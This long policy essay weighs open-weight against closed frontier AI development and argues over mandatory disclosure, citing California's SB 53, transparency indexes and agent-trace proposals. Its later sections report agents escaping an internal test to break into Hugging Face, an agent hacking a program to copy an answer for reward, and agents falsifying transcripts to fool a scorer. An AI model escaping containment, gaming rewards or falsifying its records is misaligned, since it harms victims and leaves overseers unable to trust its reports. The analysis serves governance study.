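# Open and Closed Development of Frontier AI: Can Disclosure Rules Offset the Incentive to Hide Safety Problems?

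## What open and closed development mean, and what it takes to hold a developer to account

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They write text and software, answer questions in most fields, and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer without supervision. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. Laws that single out these models usually identify them by the computing power used to train them, which is easier to measure than capability.

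The company that trains a model knows more about its faults than anyone else. Its staff see the bad test results and odd behaviour that came up before customers had access. Users, governments and people a misused model might harm all have reason to want that knowledge, but revealing it can reduce the company's sales, help a rival or lead to a lawsuit. One proposed remedy is open development, in which a company publishes some or all of a model's components. In closed development, the company keeps them private and sells access to a controlled service. Another proposed remedy is a disclosure requirement, a legal duty to reveal specified information to the public, a regulator or another named party. Whether either remedy holds a developer to account for a safety failure depends on what the developer reveals, who receives it and what the recipient can do in response.

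### Degrees of openness

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts and which determine how the model responds. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) counts a model as open if its weights are widely available, whether or not the developer also releases code or data, and counts every other model as closed. This division is blunt but justified, because nobody can recall weights once they are released. It also affects who can police a model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) observes that a company hosting its own model can watch for misuse and cut a customer off, though it may also see whatever its users type. Downloadable weights let outsiders audit the model on their own machines, but also let them alter its safeguards.

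Whether a developer releases its model's weights is too coarse a test for holding it to account. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy and adopts a gradient of access proposed by the researcher Irene Solaiman. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a similar scale. Flamingo, a Google model that outsiders could not use at all, is at the closed end. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, which came with downloadable weights, are further along. BLOOM is more open than these because BigScience, the research collaboration behind it, released its weights, data and code, though it restricted their use. Models with no restrictions are at the open end.

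A company decides separately whether to release each part of a model, so even a gradient from closed to open is too simple. Releasing one part also doesn't make up for withholding another. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) notes in its survey of earlier schemes that no one can rebuild a model from its training data without the code.

| What the developer releases | What an outsider can do with it | Example |
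|---|---|---|
| Access to a hosted service | Use and probe the model on the developer's terms | Anthropic's Claude |
| Weights | Run, test and alter the model without permission | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Training code | Study the training process, and repeat it given the data and the hardware | OLMo, from the research institute Ai2 |
| Training data | Examine what the model learned from | OLMo; in part, Nvidia's Nemotron |
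| Methods | Read how the developer designed and trained the model | Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K3 |
| Test results | See which dangers the developer looked for and what it reports finding | OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 |
| Internal records | Compare the published account with what staff knew | Seldom seen outside the company |

The phrase "open source" blurs these distinctions. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves it for models released with training data and code as well as weights, a standard most well-known open models don't meet. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the information about training data called for in the usual definition, which comes from the Open Source Initiative. Many open models also come with conditions. For example, Lambert reports that a business selling access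 to Kimi K3 needs a separate agreement with Moonshot above a threshold of $20 million.

Two releases by Moonshot, a Beijing company, show that a developer can be open in some ways and not in others. In July 2026 it released Kimi K3 with weights, a technical report and some of the software used to train it. Its notice of the release, which the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 carried under the title *Kimi K3开放日* ("Kimi K3 Open Day"), lists the model's architecture, its training methods and full results on nearly twenty internal test sets, but mentions no safety tests. The notice is only an overview, so Moonshot may have run such tests, but somebody who relied on it could not tell whether anyone had checked K3 for dangerous abilities.

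The pattern nearly reversed with the upgraded K3.1 Pro in October. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes a launch post that took the place of a technical report and included an unusual section, a frank account of how Moonshot had measured and reduced the model's ability to write working exploits (code that breaks into other software). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed hacking data from the training data before releasing the weights. Nobody outside Moonshot could check any of this until the weights came out on 4 November. Anyone with the hardware can now test how well the model writes exploits, but the weights do not show what Moonshot removed from the training data, so outsiders still have to take Moonshot's word for that part.

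### How frontier development closed

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory and promised to be open. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. The promise may have been qualified from the beginning. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), published the next day, quotes the laboratory's website as saying that AI should spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". On OpenAI's page today, the phrase ends "as possible", without "safely".

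OpenAI retreated from openness model by model. It released its language model GPT-2 in stages, and Commey calls this staged release the canonical example of using time as a policy instrument. OpenAI then published the weights and many details of Whisper, a speech model, but a few months later it withheld nearly everything about GPT-4. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) uses this contrast to show that one company can follow different policies for different models.

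GPT-4 is usually taken as the turning point. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covers the model's exam scores at length (it placed around the top tenth on a simulated bar exam) but gives no details of its size, architecture, hardware, training data or training method. The report cites "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models as the reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that the secrecy was primarily about competition, and that safety would become a weightier reason as models grew more capable. His ranking matters because outsiders who find a gap in a technical report cannot tell which motive produced it.

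Yet the same report included what OpenAI called an extensive system card, which covered risks including bias, disinformation, cybersecurity and weapons proliferation. It also described how outside experts had attacked the model to find its weaknesses. OpenAI also published the code of Evals, its software for testing models. So in 2023 a company could write at length about a model's dangers while keeping secret almost everything about how it had built the model.

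### Who is open and who is closed in late 2026

The best models are closed. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on an index designed to rank models over time and measured how long ago a closed model first matched the leading open-weight models. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, had 337, a score that an earlier Claude had reached 93 days before. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

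On some work, the gap between open and closed models is larger than a lag of three to six months suggests. Amazon (2026), which released Ergo's weights on 1 December, tested the model on tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of the training data. Ergo scored 65, ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro at 59 but well below Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 85 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 81. Raschka also points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A private model sits at the Flamingo end of the scale, and its developer may already rely on it for internal work while outsiders cannot query it.

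"Open" and "closed" describe models better than they describe companies. Meta became known in AI for its downloadable Llama models, later turned to closed models, and reversed course in October 2026 by releasing the weights of Muse Spark Open (Chen, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*). Meta presents it as a model for coding and agentic work (Meta, 2026, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*) and plans to keep its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). OpenAI and Google sell closed flagships and also give away the weights of other models, gpt-oss and Gemma. The best-known developers of open weights are the Chinese companies Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. Releases that include data and code come mostly from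 research groups such as Ai2 and EleutherAI.

### Kinds of disclosure

Whether a company releases its model's weights does not determine how much else it discloses. Developers publish most of their safety information in two types of document. In a safety framework, a developer sets out in advance which severe risks it will test for and what it will do if a model reaches a stated threshold. In a system card, it reports the tests it ran on a particular model, the faults it knows of and the safeguards it added. The two documents are most useful when read together. For example, Chen reports that when Meta released Muse Spark Open, it said the model had met the thresholds of its internal risk framework. To interpret that claim, a reader needs the framework to learn what the thresholds are, and the test results to learn how close the model came to them. The developer writes both documents, and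 outsiders can't easily tell if it has left something out.

Who receives the information matters as much as what it contains. Suppose a company finds that its model can break into a common type of server. A public announcement warns the owners of those servers but also tips off attackers. A confidential report to a regulator avoids alerting attackers but leaves the public dependent on the regulator to act. An outside evaluator with access to the model can check whether the finding is right and whether the repair works, usually on terms the company sets. If the model has already broken into a server, that server's owner needs to know at once, and in more detail than the public does. In the 2023 GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to share further technical details selectively, with third parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against scientific openness.

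The usefulness of a disclosure depends partly on its timing. If test results are disclosed before a model is released, the release can still be stopped. Reports on a fixed schedule let readers compare one quarter with the next and prevent the company from choosing a convenient time to publish. Reports after an incident come too late to prevent that incident but may help prevent another. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, recommends a "trust but verify" approach that combines four measures: published information, third-party evaluation, a system for reporting harmful events after release, and protection for whistleblowers. Whistleblowing differs from the other sources of information because the company does not decide what is disclosed.

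Finally, disclosures differ in legal force. Most of what developers have published about safety began as a voluntary practice, and a company can rewrite or drop a voluntary practice when it becomes awkward. A statute can specify what a developer must disclose and by when, and set a penalty for failing to comply, as California's does for serious events it defines as critical safety incidents.

### What accountability requires

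Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, which may be a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a single journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. People often use "accountable" as loose praise for organisations that seem open or well run, and Bovens wanted a definition that an observer could check against the facts. He was writing about the public bodies of the European Union, but his definition also fits companies fairly well. Later scholarship, such as *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, keeps the same order, from answerability through debate and judgement to consequences.

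Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some think reporting, justification and debate are enough. Bovens includes consequences, arguing that the possibility of a sanction, even if it is never used, distinguishes being held to account from providing information without commitment. He accepts many forms of consequence, including fines, damages and a reputation ruined by bad publicity. The forum doesn't have to impose them itself. An ombudsman who can only expose a failing may still be effective if parliament acts on the findings.

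The system card OpenAI published when it launched GPT-4 only partly met this standard. OpenAI described the model's risks in it but was free to decide what to include. Fortune acted as a forum of sorts when it questioned Sutskever about the secrecy, but it could not compel an answer, and it found that some of his replies seemed designed to sidestep serious discussion of how the model worked. The magazine's only sanction was an unflattering article. Bovens makes the general point that transparency in government gives a forum the material it needs but does not ensure that any particular body will examine it.

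The forums that might hold a developer to account include legislatures, courts, regulators, fellow researchers and the wider public of customers and campaign groups. A system card goes mainly to the wider public, where Bovens most doubts that full accountability exists, since the power to judge and to sanction is often missing. Customers can leave if they understand what they have read and have a better alternative. A regulator that can demand documents and levy fines is in a stronger position, even if the public never sees those documents. Accountability can also work before anything has gone wrong, because officials who expect hard questions adjust their conduct, and a developer that expected them would presumably do the same.

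Open weights let more people investigate a model, but they can only answer questions about the model itself. A researcher can test whether Kimi K3.1 Pro writes working exploits and publish the result without Moonshot's consent, which someone with only a system card cannot do. The weights don't show what the developer's staff knew at release, which warnings they overrode, or whether they ran a test twice and reported the better result. Bovens's definition of accountability concerns conduct, and most evidence of conduct is in internal records.

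Open weights also worsen what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that outsiders cannot tell who should answer for it. If a stranger downloads a model, removes its safeguards and offers the result through another company's servers, and it then does harm, a court must work out what the developer, the stranger and the hosting company each did before it can judge any of them. When a company serves its own closed model, it is clearer who should answer, but that company also holds nearly all the evidence.

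## The case for mandatory disclosure with independent checks

The best-known argument for disclosure requirements emerged after California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have placed broad duties on AI developers, in September 2024. He asked a group of scholars to advise the state, and Bommasani and colleagues delivered their advice in June 2025. They backed no particular bill, but within months Newsom had signed a narrower one, SB 53, whose drafters drew on their principles (Singer and Phillips-Robins 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues 2026), a guide to putting the law into practice, restates the position. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published it in November 2026. It argues that developers have most of the technical expertise, so the state should trust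 them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies should have the means to verify their claims. Singer was a lead writer of both the 2025 advice and the guide, so the guide develops the argument but isn't independent support for it.

### Why the evidence has to come from developers

The first argument for mandatory disclosure is that AI developers know more about their products than the public does. Bommasani and colleagues compare them with tobacco and oil companies, which had the same advantage. Cigarette makers' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, yet from 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed how uncertain the science was. ExxonMobil called climate projections speculative while its own scientists were making fairly accurate ones. Some people who commented on a draft of the California report thought the comparison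 unfair, since AI companies already publish safety frameworks and system cards voluntarily. Bommasani and colleagues decline to attribute the same motives to AI companies, but the comparison requires only that a seller has private evidence of harm and something to lose by sharing it. In one respect AI is harder for outsiders to check, because doctors could count lung cancers without the cigarette makers' help, whereas outsiders cannot study a model that its developer has never let them use.

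A second premise is that governments have to act before the evidence is complete. If they regulate early, they may impose useless rules, and if they wait, they may be too late to prevent serious harm. Bommasani and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", a term from an international scientific report on AI safety. Disclosure requirements help because they produce evidence whether the risks prove large or small. Bommasani and colleagues cite the early internet as a warning about delay. Researchers had described its security weaknesses long before 1988, when the Morris worm, a student's experimental program, infected 5 to 10 per cent of all connected machines within a day. Governments dealt with such incidents one at a time, and by the time the network had become commercial, its weaknesses were too deeply built in to remove.

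The dilemma has since eased somewhat. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that models have now found and exploited unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without permission. These incidents strengthen the case for rules, though they arguably weaken the case for rules meant mainly to gather evidence.

Voluntary publication has not filled the gap. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies on how much they disclose, including in six areas related to the release and use of their models. Alibaba and xAI scored zero in three of these areas and DeepSeek in four, while IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs disclosed a great deal. The index attributes the differences to choice, since the companies face much the same constraints. That helps the case for a mandate, because a law can change a choice more easily than it can remove a technical obstacle. *Do AI Companies Make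 Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on their promises to the Biden administration, using only what the companies themselves had published. A low score may therefore mean that a company kept its promise but published no proof, which an outsider cannot distinguish from a broken promise.

The last premise is that someone can check published claims and punish false ones. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. But as enacted, the law relied more on trust than on verification, since legislators had removed a requirement for outside audits before passing the bill, as Singer and Phillips-Robins record. The advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state must rely on press reports, whistleblower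 tips and the attorney general's own suspicions.

### How the four measures support one another

Suppose a developer writes in a system card that its model will not help a novice break into a hospital's computers. An outside evaluator can test that specific claim. If the evaluator gets past the safeguards in an afternoon, the public learns that the claim was wrong, but not whether the developer knew, which an employee might be able to reveal. Reports from hospitals would show whether the flaw had done any damage. Bommasani and colleagues expect their four measures to work together in roughly this way.

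Proponents of mandatory disclosure want developers to publish how they acquire training data, their safety and security practices, how they test models before release, and how people use those models afterward. They argue that most of this should be public because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm. They also want developers to disclose how long outside evaluators had, how much access they got, who paid them, and whether they were free to publish. Without those details, a reader may mistake a brief, paid inspection for a thorough one.

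Evaluators need legal protection as well as access. Many companies' terms of service forbid the kind of probing that safety research requires, so a researcher who reports a flaw risks a ban or a lawsuit. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise not to penalise good-faith testers. People who test ordinary software for security flaws already have similar protection. Bommasani and colleagues add that a finding about one model often matters to other companies, because a prompt that gets past one model's safeguards may get past another's. They therefore want a system that sends findings to everyone who may need to act, which a private arrangement between an evaluator and one developer would not do.

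Whistleblower law often protects only people who report illegal acts, but a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may have broken no law. Bommasani and colleagues suggest protecting good-faith reports of a wider range of risks. A rule that binds companies to their published frameworks can also protect some of these reports, since it can make breaking a safety policy illegal.

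They propose requiring developers to report adverse events, meaning harm that appears after release, and letting users report them voluntarily. They would begin with a narrow list of harms, so that trivial reports do not bury important ones, and widen it as regulators learn. They admit that people under-report even where reporting is compulsory. They also suggest that a developer might be exempt from some later reports if it had done enough verifiable testing before release and published a summary. This fits badly with their other suggestions, since reports of harm are valuable largely because they reveal what the tests missed.

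The authors also expect disclosure to change how companies compete. If customers could see which developers took verified precautions, careful companies would have an advantage, and they might also face fewer lawsuits. The authors say the downsides of disclosure would be small because companies already produce most of the information internally, competitors already know some of it, and developers can fix specific vulnerabilities before the details are published. They strongly believe the industry has not yet reached the Pareto frontier, the point beyond which more openness requires giving up something else, such as security or trade secrecy. They do not estimate how large the downsides would be.

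### A worked example: models at work inside the company

The burden of disclosure depends on what developers have to disclose. Internal deployment is a useful test case because outsiders know least about it. SB 53 requires developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally and to send the state regular summaries, but it leaves the contents of those summaries fairly open. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of what to disclose. The proposal covers any model that does "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's core systems, even if customers can use the same model. If such a model were misaligned or an attacker had tampered with it, it could distort safety research or corrupt the training data of its successors.

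| Category | What the developer would disclose | Benefit | Risk | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; scores on tests of AI research skill; share of computing power they use | Outsiders see jumps in ability early | Reveals strategy and may prompt rivals to speed up | Publish late or in summary; give regulators the detail |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do; how long they run without human direction; how much of their work people review | Shows how far an internal accident could spread | Reveals working methods and attracts criticism | Publish a summary; give trusted outsiders the detail |
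| Mitigations | What monitoring exists; how staff have tried to defeat it; results of tests for misbehaviour | Reassures outsiders and lets experts find weak points | Helps attackers, or the model itself, evade the safeguards | Publish training methods; share details of safeguards through secure channels |
| Governance | Which uses the company forbids; who has access; how staff respond to worrying behaviour | Shows whether the rules match the dangers | Exposes weak procedures and may discourage self-examination | Let outsiders review the procedures in confidence |

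The risks in the table are of different kinds. If a rival learns how a company trains its models, the company loses something and the public gains little, so a summary is a sensible compromise. But disclosure is meant to show regulators problems such as poor monitoring, even though the company loses something then too. Charnock and colleagues concede that confidentiality can't protect a developer from a regulator's disapproval, but argue that finding weaknesses early is in the developer's interest anyway.

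A harder problem is that a company required to report any safety problems it finds has a reason not to look for them. Confidential review weakens that incentive but doesn't remove it. The wording of the questions may help more. Charnock and colleagues would ask each developer how it has stress-tested its safeguards, so a company that had avoided such tests would have to admit it or lie.

They acknowledge the full list is long and pick out four items that they think offer the most benefit for the least effort: which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, how internal models' abilities differ from those of public models, what safeguards are in place, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They would have companies report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changes significantly. The fixed deadline matters because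 the developer decides what counts as a significant change. Companies would publish one report for general readers and give a fuller, private one to regulators or trusted evaluators.

All of this depends on the developer's honesty. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a company could understate its risks if nobody outside can check, but they believe it has little incentive to do so, because a written record could be used against it later. That seems optimistic, since a false report can hurt the company only if someone discovers the truth, and few people inside a company are in a position to do that. The outside reviews they cite are better evidence that checking is possible. A researcher from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR later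 examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a joint report on risk. Both reviews went ahead because the companies agreed to give access.

### Transparency washing

A company can comply with a disclosure law and still reveal very little. It might publish a long document full of test scores but omit the one test that went badly, or describe its safeguards too vaguely to be proved wrong. Bommasani and colleagues discuss this objection as "transparency washing", citing a 2021 article by Monika Zalnieriute. Critics who use the term fear that campaigners and officials will spend their effort on winning disclosures while companies' conduct stays the same.

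The authors grant that transparency guarantees neither accountability nor redress for people who have been harmed. But they argue that public information makes accountability more likely, because governments, journalists, campaign groups and academics can all use it, provided that clear standards govern what companies publish. They add that whoever demands the information should plan how to analyse it and base decisions on it.

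That reply depends mostly on the standards and the plan, and a legislature can require disclosure without supplying either. SB 53 lets each company choose the standards and methods in its framework and then holds the company to them, so a cautious lawyer would advise promising as little as possible. The list from Charnock and colleagues shows what a tighter standard might look like, but only one of its four priorities, the proportion of changes that an expert reviews, calls for a number. A developer could answer the other three in reassuring generalities. Charnock and colleagues intended the list as a minimum, and they worry that companies will treat it as all they need to disclose.

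### Who does the checking

California has begun to supply the verification that SB 53 lacked. In September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws, one setting up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for risk and the other creating a state register of AI auditors (StateScoop, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). Commenters on the California report had warned in 2025 that evaluators lacked both agreed standards and adequate access to models. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls of compulsory audits.

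Two months later, the state's Government Operations Agency recommended going further. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists proposals for mandatory independent testing throughout a model's development and for wider incident reporting. The agency also wants the state, rather than the companies, to set baseline safety standards. That would rely much less on trust than the position Bommasani and colleagues set out in 2025, and it would give outside evaluators a common standard to test against.

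Independent checks need people who understand frontier models and have no stake in the result, and few people meet both conditions. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California report and helped write the Carnegie one, now works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the Carnegie report, has joined OpenAI. Michael Chen, who also helped write it, has moved to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports under SB 53. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues disclose all three moves and state that each man finished his work on the report before changing jobs. The moves don't weaken the argument itself, but they suggest that many people qualified to verify a developer's claims will have worked for a developer or may be considering it.

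## The case for open development

Supporters of open development argue that publishing a model lets anyone check its developer's claims, without a regulator having to appoint auditors or the company having to let them in. This would help if few qualified people can check those claims without some tie to a developer. The best-known supporter is Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts millions of models and datasets. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) goes further than most, publishing the training data and code of its OLMo models along with the weights. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, has long argued for open software and now makes a similar case for open AI.

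Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and their co-authors made an academic version of the argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). In Commey's summary, they held that the risk of an open model has to be measured against what people could already get elsewhere, and that easy customisation and weak monitoring produce both the harms and the benefits. Bommasani later helped write the California report, and Delangue also wants disclosure rules, so this camp overlaps with the previous one, though the two differ over whether outsiders should need permission to examine the models.

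### What each level of access lets outsiders check

An evaluator with black-box access can only query a model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, and white-box access opens them fully. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses these terms for evaluators whom a company admits, but they also describe the public's access. Customers of a hosted service have black-box access, while anyone who downloads a model's weights has white-box access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most third-party evaluators get only black-box access.

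Service access is good for finding faults that show up in use. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped an internal test and broke into Hugging Face. *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Delangue's account that when his staff asked leading closed models for help, the safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. This is one victim's account rather than a controlled study, but customers are well placed to notice that kind of fault. They can't repair it, however, and Hugging Face instead switched to Nvidia's version of GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, which it ran on its own machines. The company used the model to review more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face CEO isn't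 suing OpenAI*.

Testing a model through questions and answers gives much weaker evidence that a fault is absent than that one is present. Evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and they may miss an ability that a better prompt would bring out. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable at detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model behave badly.

Anyone with a model's weights can alter the model and observe the results. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that testing a model's answers gives only a lower bound on its worst behaviour, while tampering with the model gives a tighter upper bound. (Z.AI, which develops open-weight models, co-wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a safety organisation.) Their best example concerns "unlearning", a family of techniques for removing hazardous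 knowledge from a trained model. Researchers broke the leading methods by fine-tuning the models (training them a little further) on as few as ten examples unrelated to the hazard, and also by editing particular directions in the models' internal activity. The techniques had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. An evaluator who could only ask questions might well have passed such a model as safe. An attacker could use the same ten examples to recover the knowledge.

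Tracing some faults requires the training code as well as the weights. *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (2026) is an audit of small models that approximate a calculation used in running electricity grids. The auditors described the same grid in different but equivalent ways and found that the models' answers depended on the description. Because the developers had released code and weights, the auditors could compare each trained network with an untrained copy and measure whether training had reduced the fault or made it worse. These models are nothing like frontier models, but the audit usefully lists what the work required. Besides the weights, the auditors needed the exact preparation of the input data, the order of its columns and a working path from a documented case to a result, and few developers of large models publish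 that much.

Training data can help explain why a model behaves as it does. *Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a method that looks for patterns in how fine-tuning changed a model's weights and matches them to topics. In Ai2's OLMo, it found three patterns related to Midjourney, an image generator, which suggested that Ai2 had trained the model on Midjourney prompts. The researchers could check because Ai2 publishes its data. They sampled 3,000 fine-tuning examples, had another model sort them by topic, and found Midjourney content in 0.10 per cent of one dataset and 0.13 per cent of another, which is three or four examples in a sample of that size. Political content was far more common, at up to 3.74 per cent, but the method found no pattern for it. The researchers suspect that data can be present without changing behaviour much. Writing Midjourney prompts is harmless, but an auditor could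 use the same check on a topic that a developer would rather not discuss.

The more serious example at this level comes from OpenAI, a closed company. In its technical report on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when the proper tools failed. In one case, described in The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an agent broke into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and earned a reward. Nobody outside OpenAI could have found this, because only OpenAI had the training records that showed it. Supporters of openness see this as a strong argument for publishing those records.

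Even then, an outsider has to trust that the published recipe is the one the developer used. An outsider could check by repeating the training and comparing the weights, but ordinary training rarely gives identical results twice because small rounding differences between machines accumulate. *OPEN-1B* (2026) argues that, for this reason, even open-source models are not fully verifiable, and presents a model, tiny by frontier standards, whose training others can reproduce and audit. Repeating a frontier run would cost roughly as much as the original, so in practice only a rival or a government could afford the check.

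### Publishing agents' records after an incident

Releasing the weights of every public model would have revealed little about the July breach because, by OpenAI's own account, the model that primarily drove it was a research model used only inside the company. Delangue's main proposal since then has been mandatory disclosure of cyberattacks by agents, which he called for on 2 August in CBS News' *Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue on "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan"* (2026). He said outsiders should be able to see the "agent traces", meaning what the engineers asked the agents to do and what steps the agents took. People could then work out whether a human, the surrounding system or the AI itself had made the mistake. He took the idea to the Security Council in September, and Goodtech's *« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »* (2026) reports that he wanted the sharing to be binding and public.

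The Next Web's *Hugging Face's CEO wants AI firms forced to disclose agent hacks* compares the proposal to data-breach laws, which require companies to disclose leaks of personal records. Delangue told CBS that Hugging Face, as the victim, had to report the attack. LawAI, which studies AI law, concluded that OpenAI might not have been legally required to disclose its side of the incident. This is odd, because the company running an agent has by far the fuller record. Ticong (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute*, notes that the victim sees only what happened on its own systems and may have to replace passwords and rebuild servers based on incomplete evidence.

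A company can also describe the incident in its own report, but the report gives the company's interpretation of events. Traces would let other researchers reconstruct how the agents interpreted their assignment and find points where staff could have intervened. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes questions from John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at a competitor. He asked for a detailed transcript to learn whether the top-level agent knew about the hacking or whether its subagents had drifted from its aims. Researchers could not determine this from the weights or a system card.

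The one outside investigation of the traces both supports and complicates the proposal. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. These allowed them to establish how and why agents that were supposed to be isolated had coordinated through a shared message board. But they also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, by running a different command from the one recorded. All the falsification they saw was small in scale and apparently meant to fool an automated scorer rather than people. Still, a published trace is not a complete safeguard against error, and investigators would want separate records, such as network logs, to compare it with.

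OpenAI also kept the right to redact non-public information from the investigators' published account. The investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. One could take this as evidence that confidential access is enough. Delangue would presumably answer that OpenAI chose to grant the access and agreed to its scope, and that another company might refuse.

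Publication also has drawbacks. Ticong notes that credentials and details of exploitable flaws may have to be removed first, and TechSpot observes that traces would probably expose how OpenAI's systems behave with their safeguards loosened. If the company decides what to remove, it regains some of the discretion that the rule was supposed to take away, so a law would need to specify who decides. It would also need to specify what companies must record, or the easiest way to comply would be to keep poor logs. UVA Darden's business-school commentary *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) warns more generally that badly designed rules could discourage companies from reporting voluntarily.

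Delangue's proposal doesn't depend on open models, and in one respect it suits closed ones better. A company that runs its own agents has their traces, but when a stranger downloads a model and uses it to attack someone, only the stranger has the traces, so the developer can't publish them. His other remedy, wider use of open models for defence, fits his business more closely. Hugging Face depends on open models, and in September it announced a $12.9 billion sale to Nvidia, whose chips many people use to run them. Both chief executives discuss the deal in CNBC's *Nvidia Founder & CEO Jensen Huang and Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue* (2026).

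### When a company keeps its test results to itself

A company that releases its weights can still hide a bad test result, but defenders of openness argue that hiding it achieves less because someone else can run the test again. Tse and colleagues list among the benefits of open weights that researchers can look for discrepancies between what a developer claims and what its model does. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) adds that outsiders and users often see behaviour that never comes up in a company's controlled tests, which is a reason to want many such researchers. It is also plausible, though hard to measure, that a developer will be more candid from the start if it expects outsiders to repeat its tests.

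The reply works best for faults that are easy to find. Others are harder to find because the largest open models need substantial hardware and expertise to run, and frontier models increasingly detect when they are being tested. If outsiders get the weights only on release day, they find the fault when the developer can no longer withdraw the model. Repeating a test shows what the model does, but not when the developer learned of it. If a researcher finds a dangerous ability in November, the weights look the same whether the developer missed it in June or saw it and said nothing.

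Closed developers could offer part of the same scrutiny. They could give auditors full access to a model in a secure facility before release. The power-grid study suggests a cheaper option, in which a closed group runs public tests itself and publishes signed results in a shared format. Either would be a large improvement on black-box testing. Defenders of open development object that the company still chooses whether to take part, and usually whom to admit. A law could remove much of that choice. The argument for public weights would then have to depend more on how many people can examine a model than on how deeply they can examine it.

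### The comparison with open-source software

A company that hosts its own model can fix a fault for every user at once, but after weights are made public, a fix helps only those who install it. Tse and colleagues add that a large share of other products may be built on a few open models, so one uncorrected flaw can cause many failures at the same time.

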